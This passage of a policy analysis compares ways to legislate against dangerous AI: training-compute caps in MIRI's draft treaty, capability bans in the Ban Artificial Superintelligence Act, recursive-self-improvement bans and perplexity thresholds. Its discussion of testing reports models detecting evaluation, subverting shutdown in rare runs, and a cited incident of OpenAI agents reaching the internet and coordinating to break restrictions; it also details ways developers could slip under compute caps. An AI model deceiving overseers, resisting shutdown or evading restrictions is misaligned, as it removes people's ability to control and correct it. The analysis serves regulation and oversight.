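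The most important advantage of limiting training is that nobody has to build a dangerous system to learn that it is banned. A capability ban needs a model to test, and once that model exists, somebody can steal or publish its weights. Scher and colleagues add that once a system can do catastrophic harm, governments have to control its use as well as further training. They consider controlling use much harder, because it is easier to check whether chips are training a new model than to check what an existing model is being asked to do. If one failure could be irreversible, this advantage alone may justify a rule that also stops some harmless projects.

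All these advantages depend on the cap being low enough to exclude dangerous models. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces such models, so they set the cap slightly below the leading open models of 2025 to leave a margin.

### When the same ability takes less computation

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so a fixed cap permits stronger models every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They fitted 1,324 test scores from 179 models onto a single scale of ability. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, then showed how much ability rises with compute. On their scale, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points. Among leading models, better methods alone were adding about 0.297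 points a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, in two years. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall each year, which is an older estimate. The table applies both rates and gives the time the training would take on sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips their treaty leaves unmonitored.

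| Years from now | Threefold a year | Time on 16 H100s | Sixfold a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 35 weeks | 1.7 × 10^23 | 17 weeks |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 2.8 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed to match systems whose training would now just reach the ban's limit would fall below the reporting threshold of 10^22 in a little over two and a half years. After that, someone could train a system with the same abilities without having to report it.

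The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Across the three LLaMA families, Ho and colleagues found that the yearly saving in compute could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold, mostly because they could not determine how much extra compute improves ability. They also assumed that the rate is the same for large and small runs, which they lacked the data to check. With no saving, the cap would remain effective indefinitely, but with a fiftyfold saving each year it would be ineffective within months. A legislature setting a cap can't know which rate is right, and I see little in the estimate that would justify a cap meant to last for decades without revision.

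Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, support the same conclusion. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article mainly about limiting AI by a measured score. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes post-training, and many of the models used "considerably less".

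Any rule that starts at 10^26 FLOPs would miss most of the year's Claude models. One example is the Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which covers only systems above that threshold. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do as well.

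MIRI's cap, however, is a hundred times lower than 10^26 FLOP, so a model that used only a tenth of 10^26 would still exceed it tenfold. BackslashN nevertheless called the news "really bad" for treaties that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored chips may soon become dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more, and that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. The fairest reading seems to be another commenter's middle view that secret projects would be easier than treaty designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under MIRI's cap in about two and a half years.

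Compute still matters even when training runs are small. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI found, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that between July and September 2026 Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A limit on single training runs does not cover the chips that companies use for experiments and for serving customers.

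### Staying under the limit

Even without better algorithms, a developer can build a more capable system than the cap is meant to allow by moving computation to places where the rule does not count it.

Distillation is the most obvious way around a limit on training. Suppose a teacher model with 10^12 parameters writes 10^12 tokens of training text. Writing takes only two operations per parameter per token, the same as reading, so the teacher uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A student with 10^10 parameters then trains on that text, which uses 6 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. The teacher's parameters never change, so only the student's run counts, and that is about three percent of the computation that went into the student. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for much the same reason, because the final training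 run would not reflect the other computation behind them. The student's run would still need permission under MIRI's treaty, and inspectors who saw the data could refuse it. A student a tenth of the size, trained on the same text, would fall below the reporting threshold.

A developer could try to get around a cap on training runs by splitting the training into several runs. For example, it could pre-train a model with 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP and then give it eleven rounds of post-training at 9.9 × 10^22 each. Every round would be lawful in size, but the total would be about 2.1 × 10^24, twice the cap. It is unclear from MIRI's definitions whether successive rounds add up, although inspectors would have to approve each one and could see what the developer was doing. A statute could close the gap by counting all the computation that contributed to the final weights. But then a developer that starts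 from another company's published model would have to find out how much computation that model took, which companies usually keep secret.

The draft deals better with another trick, splitting a training run across locations. It counts chips in different buildings as one cluster if they work together on the same task, however slow the connection between them.

Merging models is another way around the limit. Engineers can sometimes combine the skills of several models by averaging their weights, usually when all of them were trained from the same original model. Ten teams could each post-train a copy of one model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under MIRI's limit, and then average the results. The merged model would combine 9 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training. The averaging takes a trivial number of operations, and it is doubtful whether it counts as training, because plain averaging involves no search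 or learning. Merging often works badly, so it is less of a threat than distillation, but there is no good way to prevent it with a rule that measures each training run separately.

The largest gap in a limit on training is the computation a model uses when it runs. A model with 10^11 parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens before answering instead of 500, the answer takes a hundred times as much computation, none of which is training. This can make a system much more capable without changing its weights. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of a shift towards this kind of computation in OpenAI's reasoning models, but judged that the AI of August 2025 was not yet capable enough for its use to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement quickly became outdated, and McCandlish now expects progress to speed up as AI does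 more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. On that view, a company could obey the cap on training while its existing models, running on lawful chips, worked out how to get more capability from less computation.

### Lower caps, monitored chips and restricted research

The compute needed for a given ability falls over time, so a cap can fall with it. Miotti's treaty provides for a review at least once a year. MIRI's technical body can propose new thresholds at any time, and if waiting would be a security risk, its director can change them immediately for thirty days. The body may also test models from permitted training runs to see whether the thresholds still exclude dangerous abilities.

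This is a sensible use of capability testing. Officials use the tests to help set the threshold, but judge each developer's case by the threshold alone, so developers keep the advance notice that makes a conduct rule attractive. They lose some of that notice if the threshold changes too often. Developer A's run took twelve weeks, and an emergency change in the middle could have made a lawful run unlawful. MIRI's draft does not say which threshold applies to a run already under way. A statute could apply the one in force when training began, but developers could then finish some runs that officials had just decided were too large.

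A cap also cannot keep falling indefinitely. If it had to fall sixfold a year, it would reach 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP after three years, which is below the level that MIRI currently treats as too small to report. The allowance for unmonitored chips would also have to shrink, from sixteen H100s to less than half of one after two years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the allowance would equal about one to four home computers. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous even at the threefold rate, and they doubt that anyone could monitor them or should want to.

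Monitoring chips works better against hidden training runs than against methods that need fewer chips. Under MIRI's treaty, every cluster larger than sixteen H100s would have to sit in a declared facility. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the operator's claims. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. These measures would make it hard to hide a large run or spread one across scattered chips. But if someone learned to train a dangerous model on fifteen chips, the measures would not reveal it, because the cluster would be below the threshold.

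That is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well. Capability comes from both computation and methods, and Scher and colleagues argue that if only one were limited, capability could still grow through the other. They worry about sudden jumps as much as steady progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to an earlier estimate they cite. If the research restrictions worked, the cap on computation could stay at the same level for much longer.

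The restrictions also bring back the uncertainty that a compute cap avoids. Those in the November 2025 report cover improvements in training that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources required. Suppose a team building a model for medical diagnosis tries a new way of filtering its data. The work is lawful application research if the method does nothing for general-purpose models, but probably restricted research if it cuts their training costs by a factor of five. The team does the same thing in both cases and learns from the results whether its work was restricted. The draft provides for such cases by requiring each government to set up a secure channel for reporting "inadvertent discoveries".

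The book's earlier draft is clearer but stricter. It restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods, which avoids disputes over what counts as dramatic but covers a two percent efficiency gain as well as a fivefold one. It also restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, however harmless. The narrower November wording leaves more useful work unrestricted but gives more discretion to the officials who decide what "materially" means.

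Even the narrower wording leaves its scope partly unsettled. Article VIII refers to methods for *training* general-purpose systems, while the commentary beneath it says that the ban should also cover advances in how models use computation after training. A researcher who found a better way for an unchanged model to reason through a problem would be in breach under the commentary but not under the article's wording. The treaty's research division could issue a ruling, but the researcher would need to recognize the question before starting the work.

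The whitelist avoids much of this for runs above 10^22 FLOP, because a developer only has to check whether its method is on the list. But it forbids every new method until officials approve it, including methods that would make models safer. There is no whitelist below 10^22 FLOP, where most experiments with new methods can be done. Enforcement there would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, whom governments might be able to track, but that attendance at the main AI conferences is about 70,000.

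## Banning a kind of system: definitions by capability

A team that trained a dangerous model on fifteen chips could stay within every numerical limit in MIRI's treaty. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), the number of chips would not matter, because the bill's main prohibitions depend on what a system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It is unlikely to pass in the current Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), but Casar hopes to revive part of it in the next one.

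### The bill, clause by clause

The bill covers three overlapping groups of systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes how the bill treats superintelligence and advanced AI, and Reason describes the ban on "precursor" systems.

| Group | Which systems | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Those that beat people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
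| Precursors | Those that display any one of six listed traits | Ban |
| Advanced AI | Those trained with 10^25 or more operations | Pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules; after that, companies need a charter |

The pause uses a hybrid definition, because it covers a kind of system but identifies it by its training. While the pause lasts, a company planning a run above 10^25 operations knows it must stop, whatever model the run would have produced. The capability bans would matter mainly for smaller runs and for models that already exist. Roll Call reports that after the pause, firms would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. The capability bans would then seriously constrain the largest models too.

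The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the announcement and the bill. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September defines a superintelligent system as one whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Fortune and Roll Call both describe the bill as banning systems that *exceed* human cognition, and Stan, who links to the bill's text, describes a system that beats people in *most* domains or tasks. All three are paraphrasing, but their agreement suggests that the sponsors dropped "match".

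Whether the bill also bans human-level AI depends on that one word. According to Roll Call, "superintelligence" usually means AI beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. The September wording would have banned both under the name "superintelligence". It might even have covered products already on sale. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition from that month, notes that OpenAI's president had just declared the arrival of the AGI era.

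The second part of the definition also changed. In the September summary, it covered systems able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is far easier than disempowering humanity, and a prosecutor could have argued that the definition covered a system capable of running a large disinformation campaign. Press accounts of the introduced bill mention only the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

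The summary's definition also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to show the forbidden capabilities. Without those words, a developer could release a system just below the threshold and leave its customers to make the final modification. Suppose a ban applies to models that score above 70 on an official test, and a company releases one that scores 66 but reaches 74 after a day of fine-tuning. The model is lawful under a plain capability ban but unlawful if the ban also covers systems that can easily be modified.

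"Easily" is a vague standard, because the same modification might take a skilled engineer one afternoon or a novice six months. How easy a modification is also depends on the state of the art. If somebody publishes a new fine-tuning method in June, a model that nobody could easily improve in March may become banned, although its developer has done nothing and the file is the same. Drafters could reduce the uncertainty by setting a compute budget, for example by counting as easy any modification that takes less than one percent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the budget would be 9 × 10^21 FLOP, or about six days on sixteen H100s. A budget would not help a developer whose model became easier to modify after release, so a fair statute would also judge ease by the methods known when the model was released.

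### Six precursors and four verbs

According to Reason, the bill treats any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence as a precursor and names six such traits. Reason and Roll Call between them identify five:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
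- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, lists it among the dangerous abilities the ban would cover.

Hacking and weapons design are skills, and they are dangerous whether or not they lead to superintelligence. Deception can be either a skill or a tendency. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks, but that is very different from lying to its operators on its own initiative. If the bill covers any system that can deceive, it bans nearly every language model, including small ones that run on a phone. If it covers only systems that deceive people unprompted, an inspector has to prove a tendency, which is harder than proving a skill.

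The scope of the definition also depends on whether the six traits are the whole definition or only examples. If they are examples, anything that "could lead to" superintelligence counts, perhaps including a better memory. American courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, so the narrower reading has a good chance of being adopted, but a company would have to wait for a prosecution to find out.

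The sponsors have given different accounts of what happens when a system shows a dangerous trait. In their September summary, the new department supervises the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Stan reports that the later section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Reason reports an outright ban. If an agency can order removal, the developer can fix the system, whereas a ban makes the system illegal as soon as it shows the trait.

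It is forbidden to develop, possess, fund or deploy precursor systems. Deployment includes use inside the company, which many deployment rules don't cover. The ban on funding applies to investors, who usually know less than the developer about what a model can do. The ban on possession applies even to a developer that has done nothing since training ended.

With verbs this broad, the law must rely largely on the required state of mind to separate culpable violations from accidental ones. Reason objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Recklessness is a sensible middle course for a capability ban, because strict liability would punish a developer whose model surprised everyone, while a requirement of knowledge would excuse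 a developer that strongly suspected its model would have the banned capability and carried on.

Developer B's model scored 62 after six weeks and 74 after eight. If B saw the 62, knew the score was climbing and trained for two more weeks without another test, a jury could well find it reckless under this standard. B would have a much better defense if it tested every day and stopped at the first result above 70.

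The recklessness standard has two weaknesses. First, developers say that new abilities can emerge without warning, so a prosecutor could argue that anyone who trains a leading model is consciously taking the risk. The jury would then have to decide whether the risk was justified, and people who work in AI disagree deeply about that. Second, because recklessness requires awareness, a developer may prefer not to test for new abilities. A statute can counter this by making testing compulsory, and under the September summary the department would monitor leading systems throughout their lifecycle.

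The sponsors compare the twenty-year maximum sentence to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits the scale of the harm they fear, but a developer could build a banned AI system without realising it, which is not true of a nuclear weapon.

### Three types of definition

Other texts define superintelligence differently. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes the AI in question as "vastly more capable than humans". The definition in S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, has three parts, all of which a system must satisfy, while the definition in MIRI's draft treaty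 has only one.

| Text | What makes a system superintelligent | Type of definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 public statement | It is vastly more capable than people | Comparison |
| S. 2938 (2025) | It works autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people in most domains, *and* might modify itself in ways that escape human control | Comparison plus listed capabilities |
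| MIRI draft | It could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Outcome |
| S. 5493 (2026) | It beats people in most domains, *or* could destroy or disempower humanity | Comparison or outcome, with a separate list of precursors |

S. 2938's definition is narrower than S. 5493's because it joins its parts with "and". The bill also uses the definition for a milder purpose. According to Congress.wiki, its testing programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and develop options for oversight that might include nationalisation. Misapplying a loose definition there would produce a mistaken report, whereas the same error under S. 5493 could lead to a prison sentence.

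Definitions by comparison are harder to apply than they sound. Suppose a regulator publishes a list of 100 tasks and compares System C with three groups of people.

| Compared with | C is better | C is level | C is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adults | 80 tasks | 5 | 15 |
| Working professionals | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| The best expert in each field | 10 | 15 | 75 |

If the law bans systems that exceed people in most tasks, C is banned if the regulator compares it with average adults, but lawful if the regulator compares it with professionals or the best experts. If the law says "match or exceed", the wording that the sponsors apparently cut, C is also banned under the professional comparison, because it equals or beats professionals at 60 tasks.

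The list of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. If C is good at programming, a regulator could bring it within the definition by dividing programming into thirty tasks, or keep it out by treating programming as one. The regulator must also decide how long C may work on each task, how much computation it may use and whether the people have software to help them. "Exceeds human performance in most tasks" has no fixed meaning until someone makes these choices, all of which could be set out in a statute or regulation.

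Comparison is also a poor measure of danger. A system that is mediocre at 99 tasks and brilliant at designing viruses may be much more dangerous than C. The list of precursors in S. 5493 partly fixes this problem, because a system needs only one of the listed traits to qualify.

In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez argues against defining the banned system by its consequences, because such a rule cannot apply until it is too late. Before then, every developer can sincerely deny that its own system will lead to extinction. Hernandez wants advocates to be able to name thresholds and precursor capabilities when lawmakers ask exactly what the ban would prohibit.

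This argument is weaker than it first appears against MIRI's definition and the second part of the one in S. 5493, because both concern what a system *could* do and so in principle apply before any catastrophe. But it is hard to prove that a system meets either definition. Evaluators cannot test whether a system could destroy humanity, only whether it can do things that might contribute, such as breaking into networks, raising money or designing a pathogen. In practice they would need a list of such capabilities, and under an outcome definition, they would have to write it after the developer has built the system.

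Definitions by listed capability avoid the problem because the list is published in advance, so developers know what to look for and inspectors can test for each item. But a list contains only the dangers its drafters thought of. It also covers useful skills, since finding a flaw in a bank's software takes the same ability whether the user wants to exploit the flaw or fix it.

### Whether fuzzy definitions matter

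TsviBT, a writer on the forum LessWrong, has questioned whether a fuzzy definition is a problem, since fuzzy definitions are common in law. The law forbids reckless driving and unreasonable restraint of trade, though nobody can say exactly where either begins. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the rule on restraint of trade was too vague to support criminal charges. Justice Holmes observed that a person's fate often depends on estimating a matter of degree the way a jury later will.

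One answer is that people have a strong reason to stay well away from a fuzzy line if crossing it could mean prison, but companies that face only a fine may try to get close to it, much as multinationals avoid tax without quite evading it. A ban on AGI might well begin as part of product safety law, where fines are the usual penalty. This answer has little force against S. 5493, which threatens executives with prison.

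Prison penalties raise a different problem, because American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court invalidated a clause that lengthened sentences for anyone with earlier convictions for crimes posing a serious potential risk of injury. The clause required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Court distinguished this from the many laws under which a jury assesses the risk of what the defendant actually did. Under S. 5493, a jury would examine a real system, which makes the bill easier to defend. But if "could lead to" superintelligence is a separate test, the jury would also have to guess how a system might lead to superintelligence, when none has yet done so.

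TsviBT's comparison with reckless driving is weakest when it comes to experience. Most jurors have driven a car, and courts have decided thousands of driving cases, so the meaning of "reckless" is fairly settled even though nobody has defined it as a number. A court hearing the first superintelligence case would have no such history. Society also can't learn where the boundary is by trial and error if one of the errors might be fatal.

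A ban can also fail when its definition is precise. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a discussion that TsviBT started, one commenter recalls that the United States once banned exports of strong encryption software. The rule was clear enough for exporters to know they were breaking it, but the software left the country anyway.

### The case for banning the system itself

The strongest argument for a status rule is that it targets the danger itself, so it covers Developer B's dangerous model but not Developer A's weak one.

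A definition by capability also applies no matter how little compute it takes to make the system. Officials would not have to keep lowering the threshold, as they would with a compute cap, and developers could not avoid the ban by using the methods that get around such a cap. A student model distilled with 6 × 10^22 FLOP would be unlawful if it had the forbidden ability, and so would a model that ten teams made by averaging their weights. A ban on systems would even cover an unchanged model that becomes dangerous when its operator lets it reason for a hundred times as long.

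Defining banned systems by capability also gives developers better incentives. A company under a compute cap gains nothing from making a large model safer, because only the size of the training run determines whether the model is lawful. Under a ban on specific capabilities, the company can make its model lawful by leaving virology papers out of the training data, or by removing the banned capability later if it can show that the removal worked.

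*Why a research ban?*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It*, warns that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. A capability ban would still apply to someone training such a system at home. It would give officials grounds to seize the system or prosecute its maker, but no new way to find that person.

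### What a test can establish

An inspector applying a capability ban has to find out what a system can do. Tests are better at showing that a system has a capability than at showing that it lacks one.

Part of the difficulty is the number of attempts. Suppose a system breaks into a test network in 2 percent of its attempts. On a single attempt it will almost certainly fail. If the evaluators allow a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

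1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

A ban on systems with "the capacity" to do something is incomplete until somebody specifies how many tries count. Suppose a system succeeds 2 percent of the time. It probably has the capacity to hack into computers, because an attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked and may be happy to try a hundred times. The same success rate is much less useful when a wrong answer looks just like a right one, as it does to a novice trying to follow instructions for making a toxin.

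Rare behavior is even harder to detect by testing. If a system subverts a shutdown command once in every thousand runs, a test of 500 runs has about a 61 percent chance (0.999^500) of missing the behavior. Evaluators would need roughly 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If a company's customers started a million runs a day, it would happen about a thousand times a day.

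The arithmetic also assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Bengio and colleagues doubt this because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The result also depends on the set-up. A system that fails with a plain text prompt may succeed with a web browser, a place to keep notes and a few worked examples. Users will eventually try combinations beyond the obvious ones that evaluators can test.

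The sponsors cite an incident in which, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it, which suggests how long a problem can go unnoticed even by the company running the system.

The effect of a capability ban depends heavily on who has to prove what, because it is easier to show by testing that a system has an ability than that it lacks one. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove that the system has the ability, and a well-documented success in a test is good evidence. If a dangerous system didn't show the ability when tested, its developer will probably never face trial. In an approval scheme, the developer must show that the ability is absent, which no test can fully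 do. A strict regulator might then approve nothing, and a lenient one would approve models on weak evidence.

Critics complain that developers learn too late that a model is over the limit, but supporters of capability bans reasonably reply that developers can test during training. If Developer B's score rose steadily from 62 to 74 over two weeks, a test after week seven would have shown 68, and B could have stopped with a lawful model. A regulator could require weekly tests and order a halt at a safety margin below the limit. The margin has to be at least as large as the gain between two tests. If scores rise by six points a week and the halt comes at 67, a model that scored 66 one week could score 72 the next.

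Testing during training works less well when abilities appear suddenly, and it is a poor guide to what a model will do after post-training or with new tools. Whoever makes those changes would have to test again. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers could manage this, but if the weights are published and thousands of people use the model, hardly any of them would do it.

Another reply is that expert regulators can handle the difficulty. According to Resistbot's petition, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The first point is right, and S. 5493 provides for a scientific advisory board. Experts could choose the 100 tasks, decide how many attempts count and revise both as methods improve, but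 they could not make up for tests that fail to reveal an ability. The second point is an argument for acting on suspicion, which is possible under an approval scheme but not in a criminal trial.

### Whether today's systems already qualify

The most immediate objection to the bill is that it may ban AI already in use. Reason cites the sponsors' own September press release, in which they say that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits. If the sponsors are right, every company that has one of these models would be in breach on the day the law took effect.

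Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that people might dispute whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but sees no such problem with the word "automate." That word is open to some dispute too, because automating "the process" of AI research could mean doing all of it without people, a much stricter test than automating some of the steps. A defendant would certainly argue for the stricter reading. The press release weakens that defense, because in it the sponsors used "automate" to describe systems that already existed.

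The sponsors answer that they intend the bill to cover current systems, which Reason presents as a drafting error. Casar said in September that AI models had become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should immediately ban systems too powerful to control. Some people inside the industry agree with the broad aim. Fortune quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, who thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

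This answers Reason's objection for the most powerful models, but not for the rest. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. If the trait of deceiving humans means only being able to deceive them, it would cover a hospital's chatbot as well as a system that breaks into networks. If the sponsors want to ban today's most dangerous systems and keep the others, each trait needs a threshold. The word "greatly" is a rough attempt at one for research, but the press accounts mention none for deception.

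Bans on present systems and bans on future ones also need different arguments. Supporters of a ban on a system that doesn't exist yet have to show that it would be too dangerous to build. If millions of people already use the system, supporters also have to show that the danger justifies taking it away, and the record of its use provides evidence for or against the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that Congress needs "a more measured approach".

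### Recursive self-improvement, drafted both ways

In early November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Casar then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. Representative Ro Khanna had a similar idea in September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties.

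When the interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, which treats it as a trait of a system. A conduct rule seems more natural, since it is something that people and machines do. According to Reason, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, without a definition. The bill instead covers it through the first precursor, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

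A skinny bill could take either form. These drafts are invented, though the second borrows from S. 5493:

- **Activity:** No person may run a process in which an AI system designs or trains a more capable system, and that system then does the same, unless a human reviews and approves each new system before it continues the process.
- **Capacity:** No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy an AI system that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

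| Case | Activity draft | Capacity draft |
|---|---|---|
| A company has a model that could run its AI research but uses it only to design drugs | Lawful | Breach |
| Researchers use a strong AI assistant every day, and approve each new model themselves | Lawful | Breach, if the assistant speeds them up enough |
| A company links several weak systems into a process that builds one version after another unsupervised | Breach | Depends on whether the linked parts count as one system |
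| A company publishes a capable model, and a stranger runs the process with it | Breach by the stranger | Breach by both |

The activity draft gives much better notice. A company knows when it is about to start an unsupervised process, and it need not worry that a test result will make its existing model illegal. The draft also keeps useful systems available for drug design. Its weakness is that any company with the capable model could begin the process overnight, and inspectors would depend on internal records or a whistleblower to learn of it.

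A company could also easily reduce the human approval in the activity draft to a formality. It would comply even if its system produced a new version every hour and a tired engineer clicked "approve" each time. The drafters could require a minimum review period or an outside reviewer, but then they would be regulating the pace of research as well as its automation.

More seriously, the activity draft might not cover the acceleration that METR found. Most of it came from using AI in research, and nothing in Reason's account suggests that staff had stopped approving new models. If staff still approve new models, Anthropic falls in the second row of the table. Casar could delete the exception for human approval and ban any use of AI to develop more capable AI, but that would cover every programmer at an AI company who uses a coding assistant.

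The capacity draft would cover those assistants themselves, and an inspector could apply it to a published model without entering anyone's offices. But whether a model would "greatly accelerate" research depends partly on the laboratory using it. The same model might double the pace of research at a company with 100,000 chips and barely change it at a university with fifty, where researchers spend most of their time waiting for hardware. Officials would have to choose a standard laboratory for measuring the effect, then estimate how fast that laboratory would have worked without the model.

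Congress could also combine the two drafts. A company whose system passed a test of research ability would have to report it and admit inspectors, while running the unsupervised process would be the crime. A surprising test result would then lead to an inspection rather than a prosecution, and inspectors would already be on site if the company decided to start the process.

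## Limits set by a measured score

A ban on any model that scores above a fixed mark on a fixed test would avoid arguments over what "greatly" and "most tasks" mean in S. 5493. It would still be a status rule, but it might be nearly as precise as a cap on training compute. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a number called perplexity that could serve this purpose, and Anthropic published its objections within two weeks.

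### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second and so on,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, so the perplexity is e^1.386 = 4, the same as guessing evenly among four tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Because lower is better, a law would have to ban models that score *below* some number.

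Engineers usually quote the average before the last step (1.386 in the example), which they call log-perplexity or loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.70 lowers perplexity only from 2.7 to 2.0, so a legal limit would need at least two decimal places.

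The score depends on the test text. Program code is more repetitive than a novel, so a model will normally have a lower perplexity on code. The text must also be new to the model, or the model may have memorised parts of it. OpenAI tests on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training.

Perplexity also depends on how software splits the text into tokens. In the example, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. Suppose another model treats the same passage as a single token and also gives it a probability of 1/64. It predicts the passage equally well, but its perplexity is 64 instead of 4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A statute could solve this problem by requiring a score averaged per character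 instead of per token. Both models in the example would then get the same score.

### OpenAI's proposal

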